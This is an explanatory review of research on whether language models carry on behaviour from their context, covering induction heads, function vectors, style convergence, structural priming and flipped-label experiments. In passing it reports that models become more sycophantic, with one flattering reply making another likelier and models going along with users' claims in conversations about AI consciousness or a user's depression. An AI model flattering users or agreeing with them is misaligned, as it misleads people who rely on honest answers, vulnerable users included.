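# Whether language models carry on behaviour shown in their context without being told to

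## How earlier text can shape a model's later replies

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes what text is likely to follow. ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots run on such models. Before each reply, the model processes the whole conversation again, including its own earlier replies, and this text can affect what it writes next. For example, a model may check its arithmetic without being asked because its earlier answers ended with such a check, or make more mistakes because its earlier answers contained some. Researchers have looked for such effects in wording and style, self-checking, errors, refusals and flattery, and have often found that a behaviour recurs once it has appeared. It is harder to establish why, because several different processes would produce the same transcript, including one that doesn't involve the earlier text.

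### A conversation as one text

A language model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Code called the chat template builds this sequence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the template gives each message a role (user, assistant, or system, which is for the developer's standing instructions) and marks its start and end with special tokens. The sequence ends with the marker that opens an assistant message. The model then computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats on the longer sequence until the software picks an end marker.

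The markers are conventions. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) lists quite different ones for different model families, and the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how one developer chose a single separator token and used it on question-and-answer data from the first stage of training.

A model's earlier replies are part of its context, which is all the text it reads before it writes its next reply. Every new token depends on those replies in the same way as on the user's words. The model normally has no other record of what it said, so an experimenter can write a reply by hand and place it between assistant markers. This is called a hardcoded turn (a turn is one message by either party). In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, recorded conversations in which they had replaced the assistant's earlier replies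 with unrelated passages. In one conversation, the model apologised for these passages as its own "unrelated garbage text", although it had written none of them.

How a model continues a text depends on its training. A base model has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. *The many masks LLMs wear*, an explanatory article from Understanding AI, gives the example of a base model asked for the capital of France. The model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since lists of such questions are common in its training data. If the label "User:" comes before the question and "Assistant:" comes after it, the same model gives the answer, because an answer usually follows in text laid out that way.

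Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI first trained a model on chats that people had written, then hired 40 contractors to rank its responses and trained it further on the rankings. Post-training also makes a model rely on the markers used in that training. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that base models take plain text as input, while the post-trained versions work better with the structured format. A post-trained model has a default manner and a strong tendency to do as the user asks. But it still works by continuing text, so according to Understanding AI, one flattering reply in the context makes another more likely.

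In the broad sense, in-context learning is any change in a model's behaviour that comes from its context, without a change to the numerical weights set in training. Many researchers use the term more narrowly, for learning a task from a few worked examples. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue for the broad sense in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*. They place examples, written instructions and hints about who is speaking on one spectrum, because in each case earlier text improves the prediction of later text. The broad sense suits this report's question better, because a habit that happens to appear in a conversation is rarely laid out as a set of examples.

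### What counts as transmission

A demonstration is text in the context that shows a behaviour without asking for it. An instruction asks for the behaviour in words. Transmission has taken place when a behaviour becomes more frequent because of a demonstration, and since a single reply cannot reveal that, the definition has to be a comparison of rates:

transmission = rate after the demonstration − rate after a matched context without it

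An invented example shows why the second term is needed. Suppose that a model, given a mathematics problem and no earlier conversation, checks its answer in 30% of its replies. This is its base rate. An experimenter then places a transcript of solved problems before the new one, with a check at the end of every solution, and the model checks in 55% of its replies. After transcripts of the same length, with the same sort of problems but no checking, it checks in 45%. The demonstrated checking can therefore account for only 10 points of the 25-point rise, the difference between 55% and 45%. The other 15 points occur with any transcript of this kind, perhaps because a page of worked mathematics makes longer solutions more likely, and longer solutions more often include a check.

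Measuring a 10-point difference reliably takes a fair number of trials. With 100 replies in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so a gap of 10 could easily be due to chance. With 400 in each group, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points.

The result then depends on how well the earlier text matches the new request. Huang and colleagues took 150 real ChatGPT conversations, kept the recorded earlier replies, and had GPT-5.2 write 729 new replies at later points. Another model judged the new replies and flagged 104 of them, about 14%, for carrying over something unsuitable from an earlier reply. In an example of this fault from their paper, a user asked for code using one method of data analysis and then for code using a different method. The model copied a setting from the first program, where it was correct, into the second, where it was a bug. To test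 whether the length of the earlier text was the cause, Huang and colleagues took the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories, replaced all earlier assistant turns with Wikipedia passages or random code of equal length, and generated the replies again. The judge flagged none of the regenerated replies.

This is good evidence against length as the cause. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is, because the experimenters re-ran only the flagged cases, and some of those would probably have shown no fault on a second attempt even with the original history. The filler also removed every sensible earlier reply along with the faulty detail, so the model had nothing to build on. A closer match would have kept the old reply and corrected only the part that later carried over. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) comes nearer to this by holding the question fixed and varying the reply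 before it.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, also found, using a different method, that the content of earlier replies mattered and their length hardly did. They gave five models tasks in instalments over several turns, then replayed the users' messages with each earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". In a subset of 264 conversations, the final score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.069. It rose by 0.068 when they repeated the word to match the length of the original reply. Across all 2,973 conversations the average gain was smaller, at 0.027. Because these are task scores, they show that a model's own words affect its later work, but not that any particular behaviour was carried on.

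The choice of neutral text can change what a comparison measures. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, used three kinds of substitute for an instruction: strings of tokens about as probable as the instruction, passages of ordinary prose, and instructions for some other task. Because an instruction for another task still gives the model a task to do, comparing against it isolates the effect of the particular task, while comparing against ordinary prose also includes the effect of having any task at all.

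### Four explanations for a behaviour that comes back

If the model in the example checks its work again, it may be copying surface text. The words "Let me verify this" followed a solution earlier in the context, so they become likely when another solution ends, and the check follows from them.

The model may instead have inferred an unstated instruction. If every accepted answer in a conversation contains a check, it is reasonable to guess that the user wants checks, and post-training rewards good guesses about what users want.

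A third possibility is that the model has inferred what kind of speaker is talking. Base models are very good at this. Understanding AI reports that the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B identified who wrote an article from 143 words, though the article was newer than the model. Such inferences also change performance. Lampinen and colleagues describe an experiment by Reynolds and McDonell in which a line introducing a masterful French translator produced better translations than a few simple examples. On this account, a transcript full of checks seems to come from a careful person, and the model continues as that person would.

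The last explanation is a high base rate. Some models check their work most of the time, so they would probably have done so in later replies even if the transcript had contained no earlier example of checking.

An experimenter can tell the four apart by changing something between the demonstration and the test: the topic of the new question, the wording of the demonstration, or the speaker to whom the template attributes it.

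| Explanation | New topic | New wording | New speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying of surface text | Weakens, unless the same phrases still fit | Mostly disappears | Changes little |
| Inferred instruction | Persists if the supposed request would cover the new topic | Persists | Weakens if nothing suggests that the user wants the assistant to do likewise |
| Inferred kind of speaker | Persists, and related traits appear with it | Persists | Weakens sharply if the behaviour now belongs to somebody else |
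| High base rate | Same as without the demonstration | Same as without the demonstration | Same as without the demonstration |

The two hardest explanations to tell apart are that the model has inferred an instruction from the earlier text and that it has inferred what kind of person is writing. The best clue is probably whether other behaviours change too. A model that has inferred a request for checks should add checks and otherwise write as before. If it is instead writing as a careful person, it should also hedge more, and perhaps decline to guess at dates.

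Experimenters can make each of these changes precisely. *The Self-Correction Illusion* keeps a passage byte-for-byte identical and changes only the role tag around it. Researchers have long studied the effect of wording through structural priming, in which one sentence makes the same grammatical construction more likely in the next. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) compared sentence pairs that had no words in common with pairs that shared some. Shared words greatly strengthened the effect, and repeating the identical sentence strengthened it further. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) found a strong boost even from shared prepositions, contrary to findings in people. Surface text evidently matters a good deal, so an experiment whose demonstrations share phrases with the expected replies will tend to overstate how much of a behaviour,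 as opposed to its wording, has carried over.

### Induction heads

Copying is also the process whose mechanism researchers understand best. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process a sequence in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers work together to continue a pattern.

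Suppose a model reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", with each word counted as one token. A head in an early layer copies some information about each token into the next position, so the position of "sat" now holds information about "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, attends mostly to the position of "sat" because the information copied there matches "cat". It then raises the probability of "sat" as the next token. Once "sat" is in place, the same steps produce "on" and then the rest of the sentence. The rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. It holds for any A and B, so it works even on random tokens that the model has never seen side by side.

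For literal repetition, the evidence is causal. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that silencing all the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) reduced their predictions of artificial sequences to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Silencing an equal number of other heads made little difference. Other components also contribute to copying. In an experiment in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), the five induction heads that stood out by their behaviour accounted for only 60.8% of the gain from copying, while the wider group of components around them accounted for virtually all of it.

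Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might complete patterns loosely, matching tokens similar to an earlier token A and predicting something similar to the token B that followed it. This looser matching might account for most in-context learning in large models. Strict copying can repeat a stock phrase, but carrying over a habit such as checking, in new words and on a new problem, would require the looser process. They rated their evidence as strong for small attention-only models and correlational for large models.

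### Function vectors

A second mechanism deals with the task that examples have in common and leaves their words aside. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts made of pairs, such as words with their opposites, followed by a new word without its partner. Then they looked for the place where the model represents the task:

1. They ran the model on many intact prompts for one task and recorded the average output of each attention head at the last token.
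2. They shuffled the answers among the examples, which kept the layout and the vocabulary but destroyed the relation between the two halves of each pair.
3. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced the output of one head with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how far the probability of the right answer rose.
4. They picked the heads with the largest rise across all tasks (ten of the 448 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters) and added up the average outputs of these heads.

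The function vector for a task t is the sum v(t) = Σ ā(h,t) over the chosen heads, where ā(h,t) is the average output of head h on that task. Todd and colleagues added this vector to the model's internal state about a third of the way through its layers, on prompts that contained no examples. GPT-J's accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of Llama 2 70B, a model more than ten times larger, rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. Function vectors also worked in ordinary prose. After the opening "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave the opposite of the word in 2.4% of cases. Adding the vector for opposites raised this to 52.7%.

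The shuffled prompts are a very closely matched context, and the results with them support the same conclusion as the invented example. GPT-J scored 5.5% with no examples and 39.1% with shuffled ones. It scored 100% with intact examples because Todd and colleagues tested only questions that the model could answer with them. More than a third of the improvement thus came from examples that no longer demonstrated the task.

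Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two mechanisms by disabling each kind of head in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Some heads score high on both counts, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test while sparing the strongest heads of the other kind. In models above 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads then hurt performance on tasks learned from examples about as little as disabling random heads did, while disabling function-vector heads hurt it badly. Induction heads generally mattered more on another measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Olsson and colleagues had relied on that measure, which explains much of the disagreement. The two mechanisms are still related. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads behave like induction heads early in training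 and change later, and they saw no head change in the other direction.

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model without counting its predictions for any token it could have predicted by continuing an earlier pair of tokens, which excluded 31.7% of the training text. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% below that of an otherwise identical model trained normally. Yet on 34 tasks where the examples did not contain the right answer, it averaged 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the normally trained model. A model apparently does not need to be good at copying to learn a task from examples.

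For short tasks, then, a demonstration seems to influence a model mainly through something more abstract than its words. We don't know how far this extends to habits such as checking one's work or weighing both sides, because these experiments tested nothing like them. The answers were also mostly a word or two long, and the models were small by current standards.

If a model inferred an instruction from examples, the examples should engage the same components as a written instruction. Davidson and colleagues extracted function vectors from written instructions and compared the 20 most important attention heads for each form. Examples and instructions shared seven heads in Llama 3.2 3B and only four in Llama 3.1 8B. Vectors from instructions were also much more effective in post-trained models, whereas base models could already learn from examples. A model can evidently take up a task from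 examples without processing them quite as it processes an instruction. However, Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their method could have missed a representation that the two forms share.

Neither mechanism explains how a model might settle on a kind of speaker. Research from the Anthropic Fellows programme, summarised by Understanding AI, comes closest to explaining this. The researchers found an internal pattern in three openly available models that tracks how far the model is behaving as an assistant. In simulated conversations about AI consciousness or a user's depression, the pattern weakened and the models became more inclined to go along with the user's claims. When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern, the usual assistant's manner returned at once, which shows that the pattern influences behaviour. It is unclear whether the models' own earlier replies had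 weakened it, because the simulated users were escalating at the same time.

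## Wording and style taken over from the other speaker

People in conversation tend to pick up each other's words, match the length of each other's turns and reuse each other's sentence structures, mostly without noticing. Linguists call this convergence. Convergence in a language model is a simple case of carrying on behaviour from context, because nobody has asked the model to adopt the user's style. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested for convergence by having models take over one side of conversations between people.

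### Models in place of one speaker

Blevins and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 in four sizes each, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran the base and post-trained versions of every size, sixteen models in all. Each model read the first five turns of a conversation, wrote the sixth, and then wrote every second turn until the end, while the other speaker's turns stayed as they were in the original. The conversations came from three English collections: 707 everyday dialogues for language learners (DailyDialog), 1,000 conversations from film scripts, and 1,000 interviews from the American radio network NPR. Each model wrote 10,766 replies.

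The human baseline for each of these replies is what the original speaker said at that point. For the random baseline, Blevins and colleagues put an utterance from another conversation in the same place. This baseline shows how similar two turns are when neither could have influenced the other.

They compared each reply with the turn just before it in four ways.

The first measure compares the lengths of the two turns. If they have a and b words, the score is 1 − |a − b|/(a + b). A reply of 14 words to a turn of 10 scores 1 − 4/24, or about 0.83. Equal lengths score 1, and a reply three times as long as the turn before it scores 0.5.

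The second applies the same formula to function words, the small grammatical words that have little to do with the topic. These fall into nine classes, including pronouns, articles, conjunctions, negations and quantifiers such as "some". If pronouns make up 10% of one turn and 14% of the other, the score for pronouns is again 0.83. The overall score is the average of the nine class scores.

The third is the overlap in proper nouns.

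The fourth, token novelty, is the share of words in the reply that did not occur in the preceding turn, so a lower score means more convergence. The formula in the paper instead gives the share of words that did occur there. For example, if one speaker asks "Would you like tea or coffee?" and the other replies "I would like tea, please", three of the five words in the reply are repeated, so the formula gives 0.6, while the novelty is 0.4. The reported scores must be novelty, because random utterances score higher than real replies, and a random utterance is unlikely to share more words with a turn than the real reply does.

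The scores for DailyDialog give an idea of the sizes involved:

| Measure | Random utterance | Human reply | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.65–0.69 | 0.61–0.73 |
| Function words | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.49–0.57 |
| Proper-noun overlap | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.4–2.2% | 3.7–6.7% |
| Token novelty (lower means more convergence) | 79% | 76% | 66–69% | 70–76% |

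### How closely the models matched

Pairing 16 models with three collections gives 48 cases. The models converged significantly more than the random baseline in 81.25% of cases for length, 85.42% for token novelty, 91.67% for the average over function words and 100% for proper nouns. Their replies were significantly closer to the preceding turn than the human replies were in 62.5% of cases for length, 79.2% for token novelty and 35.4% for proper nouns.

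The figures for length are doubtful. In the paper's tables, the length scores for the NPR interviews match those for the films to five decimal places for all sixteen models, which is almost certainly a copying error. If all sixteen NPR cases counted as successes, as the printed scores imply, then 23 of the other 32 cases beat the random baseline and only 14 beat the human one. The models' replies were also limited to 40 tokens, while the average NPR turn had 48 words.

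Post-trained models generally converged less than base models. On DailyDialog, about a third of the words in a base model's reply came from the previous turn, compared with roughly 25% to 30% for post-trained models and 24% for people. The exception was proper nouns, which post-trained models repeated far more often than people did in both the everyday and the film dialogues. Blevins and colleagues suggest that base models stay close to their input because their training rewards it, while post-training encourages a model to add something new. Repeating a name from the question would fit this explanation, since it is a normal way to show what an answer is about. According to the paper's abstract, larger models also converge less, but none of the correlations with size was significant.

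Blevins and colleagues noticed a further problem with their function-word scores. A reply without quantifiers counts as matching a turn without them, and only 27% of the reference utterances contained one, so a model that rarely uses quantifiers scores high whatever the other speaker does. The largest Llama base model underused them at similar rates whether the preceding turn contained one (28.6%) or not (24.1%). The largest post-trained Gemma model, by contrast, used so many conjunctions that it matched its partner less well. In both cases the score depended largely on the model's base rate and little on transmission.

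### The speaker whose part the model took over

The models had read five turns before their first reply, and Blevins and colleagues compared that reply, the sixth turn, with each of the five. Human speakers resembled themselves more than their partners, so their sixth turn was closer to the second and fourth, which the same person had written, than to the other speaker's turns. The models' replies followed a similar pattern on most measures, although the models had not written the second and fourth turns. Those turns worked like hardcoded turns, and the models continued in their style.

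The models matched the speaker they were replacing more closely than the speaker they were answering. One would expect this if a model infers what kind of person is talking and continues as that person. But the two roles in a conversation also call for different sentences. An interviewer mostly asks questions, and questions tend to look alike even without imitation.

For proper nouns, however, the models' overlap with the most recent turn jumped well above the human level, which looks more like reusing whatever names came last.

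### The prompt, the topic and the model's own replies

Blevins and colleagues prompted every reply with the instruction "Continue this conversation based on the given context." The instruction doesn't mention style, but a model could reasonably take it as a request to fit in, since a good continuation of a casual chat is casual. They report no comparison without the instruction, so their results can't separate unprompted convergence from compliance with the prompt.

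A shared topic alone is enough to explain why all 48 cases beat the random baseline for proper nouns. A real reply is about the same breakfast order or senator as the turn before it, whereas a random utterance comes from a conversation about something else. The human baseline controls for topic better, because the original speaker was talking about the same thing. When a model reuses more words than that speaker did, a shared topic is not enough to explain it, though the model may have kept closer to the topic.

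Finally, for every reply after the first, the model had its own earlier text in the context and may have been continuing that. First replies make up 37% of the total in DailyDialog, 44% in the films and 15% in the NPR interviews. After the first reply, the conversation was also slightly odd, because the other speaker was still answering what the original person had said.

Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, examined the grammar of the DailyDialog replies. A parser broke each turn into grammatical rules, for example that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Eberstadt counted how many of the rules in the human turn recurred in the reply. The largest Llama model reused 15.9% of them in its base version and 20.8% after post-training, and every post-trained model reused more than the human speaker had.

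This is compatible with the finding that post-training reduces convergence, because the replies of post-trained models contained more grammatical structure overall and so overlapped more with unrelated turns too. When Eberstadt held the number of rules in the reply constant, post-trained models had about 40% lower odds of reusing a given rule than their base versions. Base models then had about twice the odds of a human speaker or more, while three of the eight post-trained models did not differ detectably from people. All sixteen models reused more rules from the real preceding turn than from an unrelated one, though Eberstadt cautions that this difference, too, may partly come from the shared topic.

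A later study avoids the artificial prompt. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed real conversations between users and ChatGPT in eight languages, with a measure that takes account of each speaker's base rate:

convergence = P(reply has the feature | preceding turn has it) − P(reply has the feature)

If ChatGPT used a negation in 40% of all its replies, and in 61% of its replies to messages that contained one, its score would be 0.21. That was its actual score for negation in English, while users replying to ChatGPT scored 0.08. Averaged over the function-word classes, ChatGPT scored 0.068 and users 0.035. For common nouns, ChatGPT scored 0.442 and users 0.141. ChatGPT converged more than its users did in all eight languages, and convergence did not consistently rise or fall over the course of a conversation.

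The score for nouns is hard to interpret, because someone who asks for a story about a dog will get the word "dog" back. ChatGPT answers and users ask, but answering questions doesn't by itself make a person converge more. When Blevins applied the same measure to conversations in which people helped each other with the Ubuntu operating system, the experts scored 0.103 for nouns and the people asking for help scored 0.104. ChatGPT's far longer replies may still leave more room for the user's words, and users may have asked outright for a particular style. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are several generations old.

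### Grammar without shared words

Structural priming experiments get rid of the shared topic by using pairs of unrelated sentences. The first sentence is the prime and the second is the target. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* uses examples like these:

- Prime A: "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney."
- Prime B: "A pilot bought an attorney a pie."
- Target: "The professor sent the tea to the band."

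The primes have the same meaning, but only prime A has the same construction as the target, with the recipient after a preposition. None of the words in the target occur in either prime; even the articles and the preposition are different. The priming effect is the difference between two log probabilities:

priming effect = log P(target | prime with the same structure) − log P(target | prime with the other structure)

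With natural logarithms, an effect of 1 means that the target is about 2.7 times as probable after the matching prime as after the other one. This is the comparison of rates in the definition of transmission, and the contexts are very well matched because the two primes differ only in the structure being tested and the small words it requires.

GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave the target sentence a higher probability after a prime with the same structure in 65.4% of cases for the construction with a preposition and 72.1% for the one without. The rate was 60.5% for active sentences and 81.0% for passive ones. Without priming, the expected rate is 50%. Strict copying by induction heads can't explain this effect when no earlier token matches, so the model must be carrying over something about the structure itself.

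The effect still depends partly on meaning. With nonsensical primes such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", it became negative for active sentences and for the construction with a preposition, and shrank for the other two. It was weaker when other sentences came between prime and target. It grew steadily as the number of matching primes rose from one to five, but the comparison was always with a single non-matching prime, so some of the growth may be due to the longer context.

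*Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* extends the test to newer models, including base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Only 26% to 38% of the items showed a positive priming effect for both constructions. In the rest, at least one construction gained nothing from a matching prime. Part of this imbalance comes from how the effect is calculated. The two versions of a target begin with the same words ("The girl gave the …"), so any change a prime makes to the probability of these words counts in favour of one construction and against the other. Counting only the words after the point where the versions diverge made the effects for the two constructions less strongly opposed.

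The same experiments showed that primes had a stronger effect when they were unexpected, that is, when a verb that usually takes one construction appeared in the other. The same is true of people. This goes against the simple account that a model just repeats what it has seen, which would not explain why it repeats a rare structure more readily than a common one. Shared words still had the strongest influence.

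These experiments are better controlled than the work on dialogue, but they measured only the probability the model assigned to a target the researchers supplied. A structure may become noticeably more probable and still hardly ever appear in what the model writes.

### Two models in conversation

Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, looked for the effect in free conversation. They set up 17 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and gave each one a style in its system prompt, such as "hesitant and unsure" or "bold and unapologetic". Each agent then talked with each of the others about what makes a day a good day. Twelve of the 136 conversations got stuck in repeating patterns, which left 124.

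The prompts told the agents to behave as in a normal conversation but did not ask them to adapt to each other. If anything, the assigned styles should have kept their language different.

The analysis went as follows:

1. Kandra and colleagues split each conversation into a first and a second half, leaving out the middle 2% so as not to pick up the effect of one sentence on the next.
2. They took the grammatical rules that a speaker used in the second half.
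3. For each rule, they checked whether the other speaker had used it in the first half of the same conversation.
4. They made the same check against a speaker from the first half of an unrelated conversation.

The third step excludes the speaker's own earlier turns, so an agent that repeated itself would not count as adapting. The fourth step provides a baseline on the same topic, which Blevins and colleagues did not have.

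A rule was more likely to have occurred in the same conversation than in an unrelated one. For GPT-4o, the coefficient was 0.198, so the odds were about 22% higher for a rule of average frequency. In a collection of 650 telephone conversations between people, the coefficient was 0.228, or about 26%. The GPT-4o estimate has a standard error of 0.056, which makes it compatible with an effect anywhere from half the size of the human one to somewhat larger than it. The comparison may also not fully control for topic, because one conversation about good days can turn to the beach and another to work, though topic probably affects grammar less than vocabulary.

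To see how the adaptation developed, Kandra and colleagues generated 520 more conversations between two of the agents, one with a "smooth and reassuring" style and the other "analytical and precise". They kept 506 and compared how the two agents used grammatical rules in successive 200-word sections. The agents became steadily more alike, with the largest change at the start.

Kandra and colleagues interpret this as gradual adaptation to the partner. However, both agents were GPT-4o, and only a few lines at the start of the context told them to write differently. As the conversation grew, both could have returned to the model's usual style and become more alike without influencing each other. That wouldn't explain the first result, because a return to the usual style would make an agent resemble speakers in unrelated conversations as much as its partner. Ruling it out for the second result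 would require checking whether agents from different conversations, compared at the same point, also grew more alike.

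## Examples that imply an instruction

If a prompt shows five casual sentences, each followed by a formal version, and then a sixth casual sentence, a reader can easily infer the instruction to make it formal. A model that does so may be continuing the pattern, or it may have inferred the instruction and followed it. A model that matches a user's grammar is probably not following an implied request, since few people would think to make one.

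### Stating the instruction behind five examples

Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022), in *Instruction Induction*, tested whether models could state the instruction implied by a set of examples. They chose 24 simple tasks, such as forming plurals, finding rhymes, adding two numbers and judging film reviews. For each task they prepared 100 prompts, each with five pairs of inputs and outputs. In each prompt, someone had given a friend an instruction and five inputs, and the friend had written an output for each. The prompt ended just before the instruction, which the model had to supply.

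Honovich and colleagues scored the model's instructions in two ways. They measured how closely the wording matched instructions people had written for the same tasks. They also measured execution accuracy by giving the model's instruction to InstructGPT with a new input and no examples, and counting how often the output was right. For example, given an instruction to write the plural, InstructGPT should turn "cat" into "cats".

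Instructions written by the largest InstructGPT model reached an execution accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 66.4% for instructions written by people. The original GPT-3, which had no post-training, reached 6.5%, and the smaller InstructGPT models did about as badly. GPT-3 often continued the story in the prompt instead of stating an instruction, writing that the friend's output was as follows. Honovich and colleagues had checked that models given five examples could do most of the tasks with at least 80% accuracy, so doing a task and describing it are apparently separate abilities. Even InstructGPT described some tasks only roughly. For plurals, its instruction was to add an "s" to each word, which fails for "child".

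These models are now very old, but repeating the experiment with newer ones wouldn't remove its main limit. The prompt told the model that an instruction existed and asked for it, so the experiment shows that a model can infer an instruction on request, but not that models do so whenever they see examples. Examples can also fit more than one instruction. If "The coffee is too hot" becomes "The, too, hot", the task may be to pick out words containing a "t" or words of three letters. Five examples were usually enough to identify the instruction in these tasks, but a conversation that nobody designed as a puzzle will fit many more descriptions.

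### Random and flipped labels

Examples can help a model without teaching it a rule. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this by corrupting one aspect of the examples at a time. They used six models with 0.8 to 175 billion parameters and 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each test question normally followed 16 examples. They then replaced the answers in the examples with random ones, so that a glowing film review was as likely to be labelled "negative" as "positive".

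This lowered the models' scores by only 0 to 5 points, on average 2.6 for labels and 1.7 for multiple-choice answers. Other changes generally did more harm. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences mostly lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the text. Examples with only the texts or only the labels were hardly better than no examples, although Lampinen and colleagues cite later work in which a list of problems without solutions did help.

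The examples had mainly shown what kind of text would appear, which answers were possible and how to lay them out. The models could already recognise a positive review. Min and colleagues therefore suspected that examples and written instructions work in much the same way, by bringing out an ability the model already has. But the pairing of texts and labels sometimes mattered a good deal, as when one 6-billion-parameter model lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news.

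A year later, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested what happens when the examples consistently contradict what a model knows. They reversed the labels, as in this invented prompt:

- "A warm and funny film." Label: negative
- "Two hours of utter boredom." Label: positive
- "I loved every minute." Label:

When the labels in the examples are flipped, a model that only recognises the task as judging reviews will still call a good review "positive", while one that takes up the rule in the examples will call it "negative". With correct labels, both models give the same answer, so we can't tell them apart. Random labels follow no rule, so they can do little harm even to a model that would follow flipped labels, because it can fall back on what it already knows.

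Wei and colleagues used 16 examples for each label and scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed flipped labels scored lower. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a version of InstructGPT, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, where perfect reversal would have given 9.7%. The GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, the level of guessing, so the examples may have confused them without teaching them the new rule. Large models also lost little accuracy when "foo" and "bar" replaced the usual labels, even though the meanings of those words could not have helped them.

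Flan-PaLM, a version of Google's PaLM trained on tasks phrased as instructions, did better than PaLM with "foo" and "bar" as labels but was less inclined to follow flipped labels. With flipped labels, PaLM fell to 31%, while Flan-PaLM never fell below the level of guessing. Post-training does not always make a model resist flipped labels, since text-davinci-002 had also been post-trained and still followed them. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels, even though the training data contained none.

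A model that doesn't follow flipped labels may still have taken the examples into account. A person given the prompt above might well assume that somebody had mixed up the labels, and give the sensible answer, because the examples show the flipped rule without making it obvious that their author wants it followed.

### Flipped labels in later models

Most later results also suggest that model size matters. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports that flipped labels affected larger models more, with or without instruction training. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight openly available models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. On film reviews, the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.5% after eight correct examples and 47.4% after eight flipped ones. After the flipped examples, it no longer gave the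 usual answers reliably, but it had not adopted the reversed rule either, much like GPT-3.

The evidence is too weak to support Krishna Kumar's conclusion that models of this size can't override the ordinary meaning of a label. One of the scores behind it counts answers that are both correct and consistent with the flipped labels, which is impossible by definition. The prompt also told the model to classify the sentiment of the review, so the examples conflicted with a written instruction. Finally, accuracy on reviews was still falling as the number of examples grew, from a loss of 5 to 10 points with one example to more than 40 with eight, so more examples might have completed the reversal.

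Success also depends on the task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, some with little more than a billion parameters, could learn flipped labels when the task was to understand a given text. But in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), examples alone worked badly when the model had to determine whether a series of steps led back to the starting point, with the answers "yes" and "no" swapped. Further training on the task helped a great deal.

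### Copying the nearest example or applying the rule

In all these experiments the model knew something about the task beforehand. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, removed this advantage by inventing a small language for every prompt. A shortened prompt of the same kind might run as follows:

- small rop = rop-ul
- big tesk = tesk-an
- one jeb = jeb-fo
- many lund = lund-ish
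- small one harn = harn-ul-fo
- small many quib = quib-ul-ish
- big one drel = drel-an-fo
- big many vost =

The rule gives "vost-an-ish", because "big" adds "-an" and "many" adds "-ish". But the most similar example is "big one drel", so a model that copies its endings will write "vost-an-fo". The real prompts had 14 lines of examples in random order and a heading that labelled them as part of a language, but no instruction.

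Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two answers:

P(copy) = p(copied answer) / (p(copied answer) + p(correct answer))

If the copied answer has a probability of 6% and the correct one 2%, P(copy) is 0.75. Among 17 models with up to 13 billion parameters, P(copy) was at least 0.70 for six, at most 0.30 for eight, and in between for three.

The split is largely between model families, since five of the six copying models belong to the Pythia family, which dates from 2023. Size doesn't explain it, as Pythia 12B scored 0.80 while Qwen3 1.7B, a seventh as large, scored 0.09. P(copy) doesn't measure how often a model writes the copied answer. When writing freely, the six copying models gave that answer in 7% to 47% of cases and often stopped after one ending. They gave the correct answer in at most 5% of cases, compared with 30% to 93% for the eight models that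 favoured the rule.

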